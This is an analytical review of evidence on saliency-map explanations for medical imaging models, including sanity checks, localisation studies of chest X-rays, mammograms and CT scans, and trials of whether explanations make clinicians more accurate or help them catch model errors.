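Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that a good method can fail the test. If a picture shows a handwritten digit on a blank background, an untrained network responds mainly to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should use the digit as well. The two heatmaps could therefore look alike even if both are faithful.

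They therefore built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed this time. Chest X-rays may cause the same problem as the digits, since they all show the same organs in roughly the same places.

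A bad method can also pass the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that heatmaps of random noise score close to the best possible under SSIM, because two noise patterns do not resemble each other. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so some of their apparent success may come from the noise.

Binder and colleagues add that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the later layers are randomized. If the early layers pass on no signal from the surface of a lake, the later layers can't use it, so the lake should be blank in the heatmap both before and after randomization. In some networks, randomizing a single layer has little effect. ResNets, for example, have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet, its scores for 1,000 categories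 remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

They also tested faithfulness by blurring the highlighted parts of each image and measuring how far the model's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of what the scrambling test would suggest. The blurring test also has a weakness, because the model was not trained on partly blurred images and may respond to them oddly.

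Despite these objections, the scrambling test can still rule out some heatmaps. On a task where a trained and an untrained network should use different parts of the image, a heatmap that barely changes when every layer is randomized does not explain what the model learned. Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, which could also be true of a poor explanation.

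### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They trained networks on 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, keeping about a tenth of each set for testing.

To test localisation, they treated each pixel of a heatmap as a prediction that the pixel was abnormal. A heatmap scored high, up to a maximum of 1, if it covered the abnormality and little else. They compared the heatmaps with a single fixed picture of where the abnormality had been, on average, in other patients. This picture contains no information about the patient or the model, yet it scored 0.142 for pneumothorax, and Grad-CAM was not significantly better. For pneumonia, it scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight methods.

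Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and highlights regions instead of single pixels, did better than the fixed picture on both sets, scoring 0.224 and 0.519. Networks designed to find abnormalities scored 0.404 and 0.596, though they had the advantage of learning from radiologists' outlines or boxes. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network to locate abnormalities. This is sensible advice, but an outline from a separate network can't explain why the original model flagged the patient.

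The table shows the sets of X-rays on which five of the methods passed each test. A method passed the scrambling test if its heatmaps for the trained and fully scrambled networks were less alike than its heatmaps for two different X-rays. It passed the retraining test if its heatmaps for two separately trained networks of the same design had an SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Locates better than the fixed picture | Changes when weights are random | Similar after retraining |
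|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither |

XRAI located abnormalities best but failed the scrambling test. Its failure was only partial, since its heatmaps located both conditions better when the network was trained than when it was random. On the pneumonia X-rays, however, SmoothGrad's heatmaps located the disease better when they came from the random network. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test but located abnormalities no better than a fixed picture did. Guided Backpropagation also passed, after failing in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which supports the view that the result depends on the task and the pass mark.

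The localisation scores may underrate a faithful method. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest drain can lie mostly outside the outlined area, so a heatmap that correctly showed the model using the drain would score lower.

A change in heatmaps after retraining is also ambiguous, because two networks with the same accuracy may use different features, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained each of its chest X-ray models five times, changing only the random starting weights, and the overlap between heatmaps and expert markings varied substantially from run to run. Whatever the reason, a hospital cannot assume that a test of one version's heatmaps still holds after the developer retrains the model.

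Saporta and colleagues (2022) evaluated seven heatmap methods on ten findings. They measured how well each heatmap matched radiologists' outlines and, for comparison, how well other radiologists matched the same outlines. One measure was the shared area divided by the total area that either outline covered. It is strict, since two patches of equal size that overlap by half score only a third. The other was the hit rate, the share of heatmaps whose strongest point fell inside the outline.

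Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other six methods, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had irregular shapes or appeared in several places at once, as one would expect because it starts with a coarse grid. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident in its prediction.

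*Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a Harvard Medical School article about the study, concludes that heatmaps "may not be yet ready for prime time". That is fair if radiologists are to use them to find abnormalities. But the heatmaps may still have correctly shown what the model used, since the model itself may have used the wrong part of the X-ray.

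### Breast and lung scans

Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, studied heatmaps using mammograms from 1,496 women with breast cancer and 1,496 without. They trained a model on three-quarters of the women and tested it on the remaining 748. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers, and a heatmap scored a hit if its strongest point was in a box or within a small margin of it. Only women with cancer counted towards this score, because the others had no cancers to box.

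The reddest spot on the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the cancer 41% of the time. The rates for two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, were 30% and 35%. Grad-CAM's rate was still 41% when Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers that the model had correctly detected, so the cancers it had failed to detect, nearly a third of the total, don't explain the low rate. A radiologist who looked at the reddest spot would be looking at the wrong place in more than half of the correct detections.

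The design may have lowered these scores. Each breast had two X-rays from different angles, and the network received them as two layers of one image, so Grad-CAM produced a single heatmap for both. A tumour usually appears in a different position in each view, so a heatmap that is right for one could easily be wrong for the other.

Results for other scans range from excellent to useless. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports results at the favourable end. It compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines on 912 images. The map's strongest point was on the lesion in 91% of the images, and the average overlap was 0.72. The few failures mostly involved nodules that were under 3 mm across or had low contrast.

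*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* describes a radiologist's review of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that processes a whole 3D scan. The radiologist judged that 37 maps highlighted the right slice and none highlighted the core of the lesion. A 3D network usually shrinks a scan in depth as well as in height and width, so one cell of the map may cover several slices.

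Even the ranking of the methods changes between studies. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that Grad-CAM++ heatmaps overlapped with radiologists' markings by 73% in lung nodule studies, compared with 41% for ordinary Grad-CAM. In the mammography study, Grad-CAM++ scored lowest of the three methods, though the differences could have been due to chance. A developer who used the lung results to choose a method for mammograms could well have chosen the worse one.

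The same review found that only 10 studies (8%) involved people in validating the explanations. When clinicians do take part, they often judge only plausibility. In a test of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95 matched the expected abnormal region completely or partly. All 100 came from correct predictions, so this test can't show whether the heatmaps would look as convincing when the model was wrong. The clinicians also noticed that 9 of the 100 highlighted visible artefacts, which is a useful warning about the model.

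### Changes too small to see

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) subtly altered images and measured how closely changes in the heatmap followed changes in the prediction. A good heatmap should change when the prediction changes, which they call sensitivity, and stay the same when the prediction does, which they call robustness. They tested seven methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images.

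A correlation of 1 would mean that heatmaps and predictions changed in step. On the chest X-rays, the best method reached only 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without knowing how its model worked. They reduced its AUC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps. A radiologist would have had no sign from the heatmaps that the predictions had become less reliable.

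She probably would not have noticed anything wrong with the X-rays either. Two radiologists tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs and were right less than 45% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a heatmap can become detached from a prediction, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Random noise too faint for a radiologist to see would seldom harm a model this much, so alterations with this effect probably have to be designed. To test everyday robustness, researchers would need to vary things that differ between real X-rays, such as patient position, exposure and file compression.

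### Recent benchmarks and transformers

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) compared 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images, including CT, ultrasound and microscope images. It used three networks: a ResNet, a vision transformer, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with their captions. Two of its six measures test a heatmap's ranking of the pixels. In the insertion test, researchers reveal pixels from most to least important and see how quickly the model's confidence recovers. In the deletion test, they remove pixels in the same order and see how quickly the confidence falls.

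Grad-CAM ranked first overall on the vision transformer, second on CLIP and fourth on the ResNet, where the average ranks of the top four methods were within one place of each other. SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet but close to last on the vision transformer. Occlusion, which does not use gradients, ranked first on CLIP. CLIP and the vision transformer have the same basic design and differ mainly in training, so a result for one transformer may not hold even for another transformer.

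A method can also do well on average and still be unstable. On photographs, Grad-CAM and a mixture of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad tied for first place when applied to the vision transformer, but Grad-CAM's maps changed more than twice as much as the mixture's when the images changed slightly.

The medical rankings deserve only limited confidence, despite the number of tests. The researchers enlarged small medical images, and the benchmark left out chest X-rays and all incorrect predictions. It had no outlines drawn by experts, so its localisation scores measured how well the model performed when only the highlighted regions were sharp. In the benchmark's supplement, Grad-CAM with the ResNet scored 0.500 on this measure for all ten medical sets, with almost no variation between images. Because the result was the same for blood cells, retinas and abdominal organs, the measure is probably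 not detecting much. On two of the ten sets, the ResNet also put practically every image in the same category, so there was little for any heatmap to explain.

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) studied 3D medical scans with XIME3D, a framework that includes the processing steps scans go through in a real hospital. Across more than 300 combinations of settings, Integrated Gradients and a closely related method gave the explanations that were most consistent and best matched the model's behaviour. SmoothGrad was less sensitive to what the model did. This differs from the other benchmark, where SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet, but the two used different images, networks and measures. Neither provides a ranking that a hospital could apply to its own system without further testing.

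### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM has a better record than most other heatmap methods. It passed the scrambling tests on photographs and on both sets of chest X-rays, located findings better than six other methods in the study by Saporta and colleagues, and ranked first or second on the two transformers. Its heatmaps were also more accurate when the model was more confident, so the worst ones may tend to come with predictions that a clinician already has reason to doubt, if she can see the model's confidence.

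Much of the evidence against Grad-CAM concerns localisation, but heatmap methods were never intended to outline disease, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. A proof by Draelos and Carin also gives a mathematical reason to take Grad-CAM seriously in some networks. It implies that in a ResNet, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the value of each heatmap cell is exactly that cell's contribution to the score. The mammography model was a modified ResNet, so its heatmaps may have correctly shown how much each cell contributed, even though they were misplaced.

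That guarantee is narrow, because a cell can make a large contribution due to something outside its own square of the breast image. If the heatmaps were faithful, the model was detecting cancers using cells away from the tumour, which would itself need investigating.

The most practical defence of heatmaps is that a hospital or developer can test one method with one model on one task, without having to trust heatmaps in general. The lung CT results suggest that some combinations may work well.

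### What a check before use would have to show

The check should start with the trained model the hospital intends to use and a representative sample of the hospital's patients. The sample must include false alarms and missed diagnoses, because a misleading heatmap could do the most harm in those cases.

For each image, the testers could blur the highlighted region, or replace it with realistic normal tissue, and run the model again. They would then do the same to another region of equal size. For example, a model might give the original image a pneumonia score of 0.80. If changing the highlighted region lowers the score to 0.35 and changing the other region lowers it only to 0.78, the heatmap has highlighted something the model used. If both changes lower the score to about 0.70, the highlighted region mattered no more than the other one. A small drop is harder to interpret when both lungs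 show pneumonia, because either lung alone may be enough to keep the score high. The testers would then need to change the diseased regions together as well as separately.

Anyone testing a heatmap method should also use a case with a known answer, as Yona and Greenfeld suggest. For example, they could train a copy of the model on X-rays in which a small added mark determines the label, then check whether the heatmap highlights the mark. Success would show that the method can work with this type of network and image, but not that it works for every feature the real model uses.

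To test robustness, the testers should make ordinary changes to the image and compare heatmaps only where the prediction stays the same. Otherwise they would penalise a heatmap for correctly showing that the model had switched to a different part of the image. They should separately check that heatmaps change when the prediction changes, a test the vendor's prototype would have failed.

If clinicians will use the heatmap to find lesions, it must also pass a localisation test, with results reported separately for small lesions and for multiple lesions. It should clearly outperform a fixed map of where such lesions usually occur. If a network trained to outline lesions does much better, the hospital should use that network to locate them and use the heatmap only to examine the model, if at all.

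## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate?

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to test clinicians working alone, with a model's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between the last two conditions. The test of Prescience on recorded operations left out the prediction-only condition.

Two studies of medical images included all three conditions. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image.

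| Study | Clinicians alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (share correct) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Nicolson and colleagues (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |

In both studies, the prediction made a large difference and the explanation a small one that could easily be due to chance.

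### Heatmaps for grading brain tumours

Gliomas are brain tumours that doctors grade by how aggressive they are. The neurosurgeons had to decide from an MRI scan whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, or a lower-grade glioma. The diagnosis helps them decide whether to remove the tumour aggressively, take a biopsy or wait. Of the 25 scans in the test, 18 showed glioblastomas, so a doctor who answered "glioblastoma" every time would have scored 72%.

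For each scan, doctors first chose a grade, then could revise it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a heatmap. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it best matched what the model computed, though that doesn't prove the heatmaps were faithful.

The predictions led doctors to change 44 of 759 answers, 36 of them correctly. The heatmaps led them to change 13 more, 9 correctly and 4 incorrectly, for a net gain of five correct answers. When the heatmaps appeared, 105 answers were still wrong, so the doctors still had mistakes to fix.

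The effect of the heatmaps was not significant, but the result still limits how large it is likely to be. A rough calculation that treats the 759 answers as independent puts the effect between a loss of 0.3 percentage points and a gain of 1.6. The true range is probably wider, because answers from the same doctor or about the same scan tend to be alike. Even so, a gain from these heatmaps as large as the 5 points from the predictions looks very unlikely.

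Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed to help because they gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. A neurosurgeon can usually see where a large tumour is, so a heatmap that highlights it adds little information.

Many of the doctors also had little interest in the heatmaps. Before seeing each one, they reported whether they wanted an explanation. Of the 35 doctors, 23 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, including five who never did. Three said yes every time. The doctors were more likely to want an explanation when the model disagreed with them.

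The order of the steps may have reduced the heatmaps' effect. A doctor who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change her mind again, whereas in a hospital she would probably see the prediction and heatmap together. Jin and colleagues also based their sample size on the effect of the prediction, which a pilot study with six trainees suggested would be large enough to detect with 13 doctors. They did not plan the study to detect a small effect of the heatmaps.

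Even with both kinds of help, the doctors did not significantly outperform the model, as advocates of explanations would have hoped.

### Explanations for estimating fetal age

Sonographers usually estimate a fetus's age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the measurements with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues instead asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to judge age from the appearance of the head, which none of them had trained to do. Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. The model usually predicted a two-week range, such as 18 to 20 weeks. The explanations in the final round showed parts of earlier images that the model had treated as similar.

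The average improvement was small, but results varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, six improved and four got worse. The average error fell by 7.1 days for two clinicians and rose by more than 4 days for two others.

Nicolson and colleagues compared the rounds using a statistical test for two separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both. They also published each clinician's change, which allows a more suitable paired analysis. This gives a P-value of about 0.35 instead of their 0.6, which is still not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of about 1.7 days. The study was therefore too small to rule out either that explanations had more than half the effect of the predictions or that they made the clinicians slightly worse.

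Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the explanations in the third round. A study could avoid this by giving half of the clinicians the explanations first, although those clinicians might then remember the explanations when working without them.

The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so they could improve just by following it more often. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of the images in the second round and 98% in the third, and her error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and her error rose by 4.4 days. She wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". So a fall in error doesn't show that a clinician had learned to read the images better. But following the model more closely can't be the only reason for the improvements,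 because a third clinician's error also fell by 7.1 days even though she agreed with the model on only 37% of the images in the final round.

The clinicians who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved, but a hospital would learn who they were only after they had used the system. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, though with ten people only a very strong predictor would have been detectable.

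### Arrows on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a much larger group. The study recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant reviewed eight cases, each with a written diagnosis and supporting findings. In half the cases, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis.

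The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-specialists (P = 0.042). The gain among radiologists was 3.4 points, which was not significant (P = 0.12). The arrows may still help radiologists, though. The two gains differ by just over 2 points, and Gaube and colleagues say their sample may have been too small to detect small differences between the groups. Radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve. In the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them considerably.

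This comparison isolates the effect of the arrows, because everyone received the diagnosis. But there was no condition without advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the diagnosis itself helped.

A bigger problem is that the study measured accuracy by whether participants agreed with a suggested diagnosis, and the suggestion was always correct. A physician who agreed every time without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the arrows helped physicians find and recognise the abnormality or simply made the advice more convincing.

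A senior radiologist, not a model, wrote the advice and drew the arrows, and six other radiologists checked the material. Participants saw it labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. The study therefore shows what a correct, well-placed explanation might achieve. Grad-CAM heatmaps whose reddest spots are often in the wrong place would probably help less.

### Acceptance is not accuracy

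Some studies do not measure accuracy. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came as the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms.

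Doctors accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation, which suggests that a SHAP chart works better with some clinical interpretation. But the study did not test the clinical explanation without SHAP, so it can't show whether the chart was necessary. Doctors who reported more trust and satisfaction, or found the system easier to use, tended to accept more of its advice.

The study also can't show that the doctors made better decisions. Suppose an explanation persuades a surgeon to order two units of blood instead of four. She has accepted the advice, but whether that helps the patient depends on how much the patient bleeds.

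A high acceptance rate doesn't show that explanations make clinicians more accurate. Orlowska tested explanations in a system that recommended hospital admission or discharge for COVID-19 patients. Clinicians followed 86% of its recommendations, which was clearly too many because the system classified only half of the cases correctly.

### What a count of positive studies includes

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. The median study had ten clinicians. The review rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because it put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in that category.

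Of the 33 studies that directly measured understanding, 25 reported a positive effect of explanations, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. These results are mostly clinicians' ratings of their own experience, which can be too generous. In one of the more reliable studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs.

Of the 34 studies of decision-making in the review, 23 (68%) reported a positive effect, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found a negative effect. This count overstates the benefit of explanations because the review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI help at all. In the neurosurgeon study, one of the review's main examples of a positive effect, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the prediction produced 5.2 of those 6 percentage points. Elsewhere in the review, Ud Din and colleagues say that the heatmaps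 added no significant benefit.

The count also includes studies that measured how often clinicians agreed with the model. More agreement, like more acceptance, is an improvement only when the model is right. Ud Din and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 positive studies compared clinicians' accuracy with an explanation to their accuracy with the prediction alone, a number that would be much more useful than the 68%.

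Counting studies also gives each one the same weight. The review mentions two studies, with only nine and four clinicians, that found better accuracy with attributions, and each counts as much as a study with 35. Small studies are also more likely to produce large gains by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish large gains than disappointing results.

Larger or better-designed studies in the review are less encouraging. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) tested 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians were more accurate with the simplest form of AI help than with the more detailed versions. Natali and colleagues (2023) added coloured heatmaps to predictions for 16 orthopaedic doctors and found no improvement. By contrast, Cabitza and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy rose from 78.8%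 to 80.9% when 16 readers saw similar past cases. Those cases replaced the usual overlay explaining a prediction, so the result doesn't measure what an explanation adds to a prediction.

The review's largest study, with 118 participants, was the only one that both calculated the sample size it needed beforehand and randomly assigned people to different explanations. But its participants were not medical experts, so it provides little evidence about clinicians. The review's total of 861 "clinicians" includes these 118 people.

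### A survey in the emergency department

Ud Din and colleagues also give weight to a study of AI in actual use, but their description doesn't match the original paper. They say the study found that emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a model that coloured each part of a chest X-ray by the probability that it showed signs of pneumonia. The model was introduced in two emergency departments in southern California early in the pandemic.

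This coloured map showed the model's prediction itself, not a separate method's explanation of a diagnosis, so the study cannot test whether a post-hoc explanation adds anything.

Carlile and colleagues surveyed 45 physicians about 202 X-rays during their shifts. In 41 responses (20%), the physician said the map had contributed to a decision. The decision involved the treatment plan in 12 of these responses, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in 6. Several physicians said the map had prompted them to order COVID-19 tests, some of which were positive.

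These answers don't show whether the physicians became more accurate, because the survey had no comparison group, did not check their diagnoses, and let physicians decline to respond. The study therefore shouldn't count for or against explanations. It does suggest that a tool can be easy to use, as physicians rated this one in 86% of responses, without influencing most decisions.

### Which clinicians and tasks might benefit

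Less experienced clinicians seem the most likely to benefit from an explanation, since they have more to learn from it, and the X-ray study gives this idea some support. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), staff with less expertise also found a prediction tool more helpful, but they did so even without an explanation. Adding one did not significantly change how satisfied the staff were, how much they trusted the tool or how well they felt they understood it.

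*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public in a study of skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. The physicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Digital Health Insights adds that explanations written by a large language model did not significantly change their accuracy compared with the prediction alone.

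Those written explanations did have one benefit, which was that physicians were more often confident when they were right and cautious when they were wrong. This could help patients even if the number of correct first diagnoses stays the same, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist. A study that records only whether the diagnosis was right would not detect this benefit.

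The lead author, Orson Xu, warns in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". This is compatible with the gain among non-specialists in the X-ray study, because all the advice in that study was correct. People who know less may be more willing to follow an explanation, and so may gain more from a good one and lose more from a bad one.

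The task probably matters as much as the user. If a physician has overlooked a small abnormality that she would recognise on sight, an arrow on the X-ray shows her where to look and lets her check the advice. A heatmap helps much less when the abnormality is obvious but hard to interpret, as in tumour grading. This would explain why the arrows did better than the heatmaps, but the two studies also differed in their participants, their measures of accuracy and the quality of their advice. A proper test would give the same clinicians both kinds of task with the same kind of explanation.

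### How large a study would need to be

Explanations could improve accuracy by too little for these studies to detect. Suppose doctors who see only predictions get 88% of cases right, and a second group also sees explanations. If explanations raised accuracy to 90%, a study would need about 3,800 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they raised it to 89%, the study would need about 16,000 per group, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number required.

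If each doctor reads 25 cases, detecting a gain of 2 points would require about 150 doctors per group, and detecting a gain of 1 point would require about 640. Even these numbers are too low, because they treat every decision as independent. A skilled doctor tends to be right on many cases, so 25 decisions by one doctor provide less information than 25 by different doctors. Decisions on the same case are also related, because a difficult case will mislead many doctors. Gaube and colleagues wanted 256 physicians for their X-ray study but recruited 223, who made only about 1,300 usable decisions in total.

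Asking each doctor for an answer before and after seeing the explanation is much more efficient, because the doctor and the case are the same in both conditions. In the neurosurgeon study, heatmaps changed 1.7% of the answers. If another explanation changed the same share but produced a net gain of 1 percentage point, about 1,340 pairs of answers would be enough to detect it, or 54 doctors reading 25 cases each. This estimate again makes no allowance for similar answers.

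The heatmaps changed only 1.7% of the answers, so they could not have raised accuracy by more than 1.7 percentage points, even if every change had been correct. For a larger gain, an explanation would have to change more decisions, and most of those changes would have to be correct.

Detecting a 1.4-day improvement in estimates of fetal age would take roughly 75 to 80 clinicians, judging by how much the ten in the study varied. A few hospitals working together could recruit that many, but the median in the review was ten.

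Adding more doctors to a study would not make up for too few cases, because a misleading heatmap can push every doctor who sees it towards the same mistake. An average over 25 scans therefore depends heavily on which scans the researchers chose. Researchers could give each doctor a different selection from several hundred scans, which would cover more cases without taking more of each doctor's time.

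## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

An explanation that barely changes average accuracy could still be valuable if it prevented the worst errors. Suppose a model predicts a collapsed lung and the heatmap marks a chest drain. The radiologist recognises this as a bad reason and rejects the prediction. This works only if the explanation reveals the fault and she notices it and acts on it.

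Any of these steps can fail. An unfaithful heatmap might highlight the lung, leaving the radiologist nothing to notice. If she is busy, she might not study the heatmap, or she might see the problem and decide that the diagnosis is probably right anyway. If each of the three steps worked 70% of the time, she would catch about a third of the mistakes.

To test whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, researchers have to show clinicians wrong advice on purpose, and few have done so. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six explicitly measured safety.

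### Deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

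Each clinician assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The biases involved the patient's age, body mass index or the processing of the X-ray image. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

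Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With the models, their accuracy was:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding the heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the heatmaps (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it, but almost certainly not all of it.

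Heatmaps produced a gain of 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 points with the standard one. These gains are too close to suggest that clinicians were using the heatmaps to detect bias, which should have made the gain much larger with the biased model.

The heatmaps revealed the model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one with the colour over the bones, outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway, so they either did not recognise the fault or did not act on it. Sarah Jabbour says in the article that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". That is difficult here, because a clinician who sees colour on a collarbone has to work out that bone density is a sign of age and that the model has treated age as a sign of pneumonia.

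Accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps in both rows of the table, so the trial doesn't show that they are harmful. Taken at face value, the figures imply that predictions alone would do more harm than good if more than a fifth of them were biased, and that with heatmaps the limit would be about a third. The difference between those limits depends on gains that could be due to chance, and a hospital should not be using a model whose share of biased predictions is close to either limit.

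### Why an odd heatmap is a weak warning

Clinicians find fault with heatmaps. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly only 22.2% of the time. It is less clear what they should conclude when they disagree.

In the mammography study discussed earlier, the reddest spot on the Grad-CAM heatmap was in the wrong place for 59% of the cancers that the model had correctly detected. Suppose another model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its heatmap looks wrong at the same rate when it is right, which is 53 of those 90 cases. Suppose the heatmap also looks wrong in 8 of the 10 cases where the model is mistaken. A radiologist who rejected every prediction with a wrong-looking heatmap would catch 8 mistakes but also reject 53 correct predictions. She would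 soon learn to ignore such heatmaps, which is sensible but means she would also ignore the ones that accompany real mistakes.

The safety argument therefore holds only if explanations look bad mainly when the advice is bad. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this by varying whether the explanation and the advice were correct. Explanations helped when the two matched in correctness, and reduced performance when, for example, correct advice came with an explanation full of inaccuracies. Correct explanations also misled people into agreeing with wrong advice. For example, a reader who confirms that a text accurately describes a shadow on the lung might then be more likely to trust the wrong diagnosis that follows.

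### Skin photographs and lay people

In their dermatology study, Xu and colleagues compared four displays: a prediction with the model's confidence, and the same prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote the explanations. It was given the diagnostic model's prediction and produced reasons for it, whether the prediction was right or wrong, so these explanations are unlikely to reveal a mistake.

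The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or harmless moles. For every participant, the model was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the model's help. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
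| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest gain when the model was right and the largest loss when the model was wrong. The explanation performed better overall only because the model was usually right.

An explanation that helped people judge the advice would increase the gain and shrink the loss, but none of these did. With every display, the loss was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain, so the explanations seem to have made people follow the model more often without improving their choice of when to follow it.

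In one example, the model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. The written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a recognised warning sign. Someone without medical training could see some asymmetry in the mole and feel reassured that the model was right.

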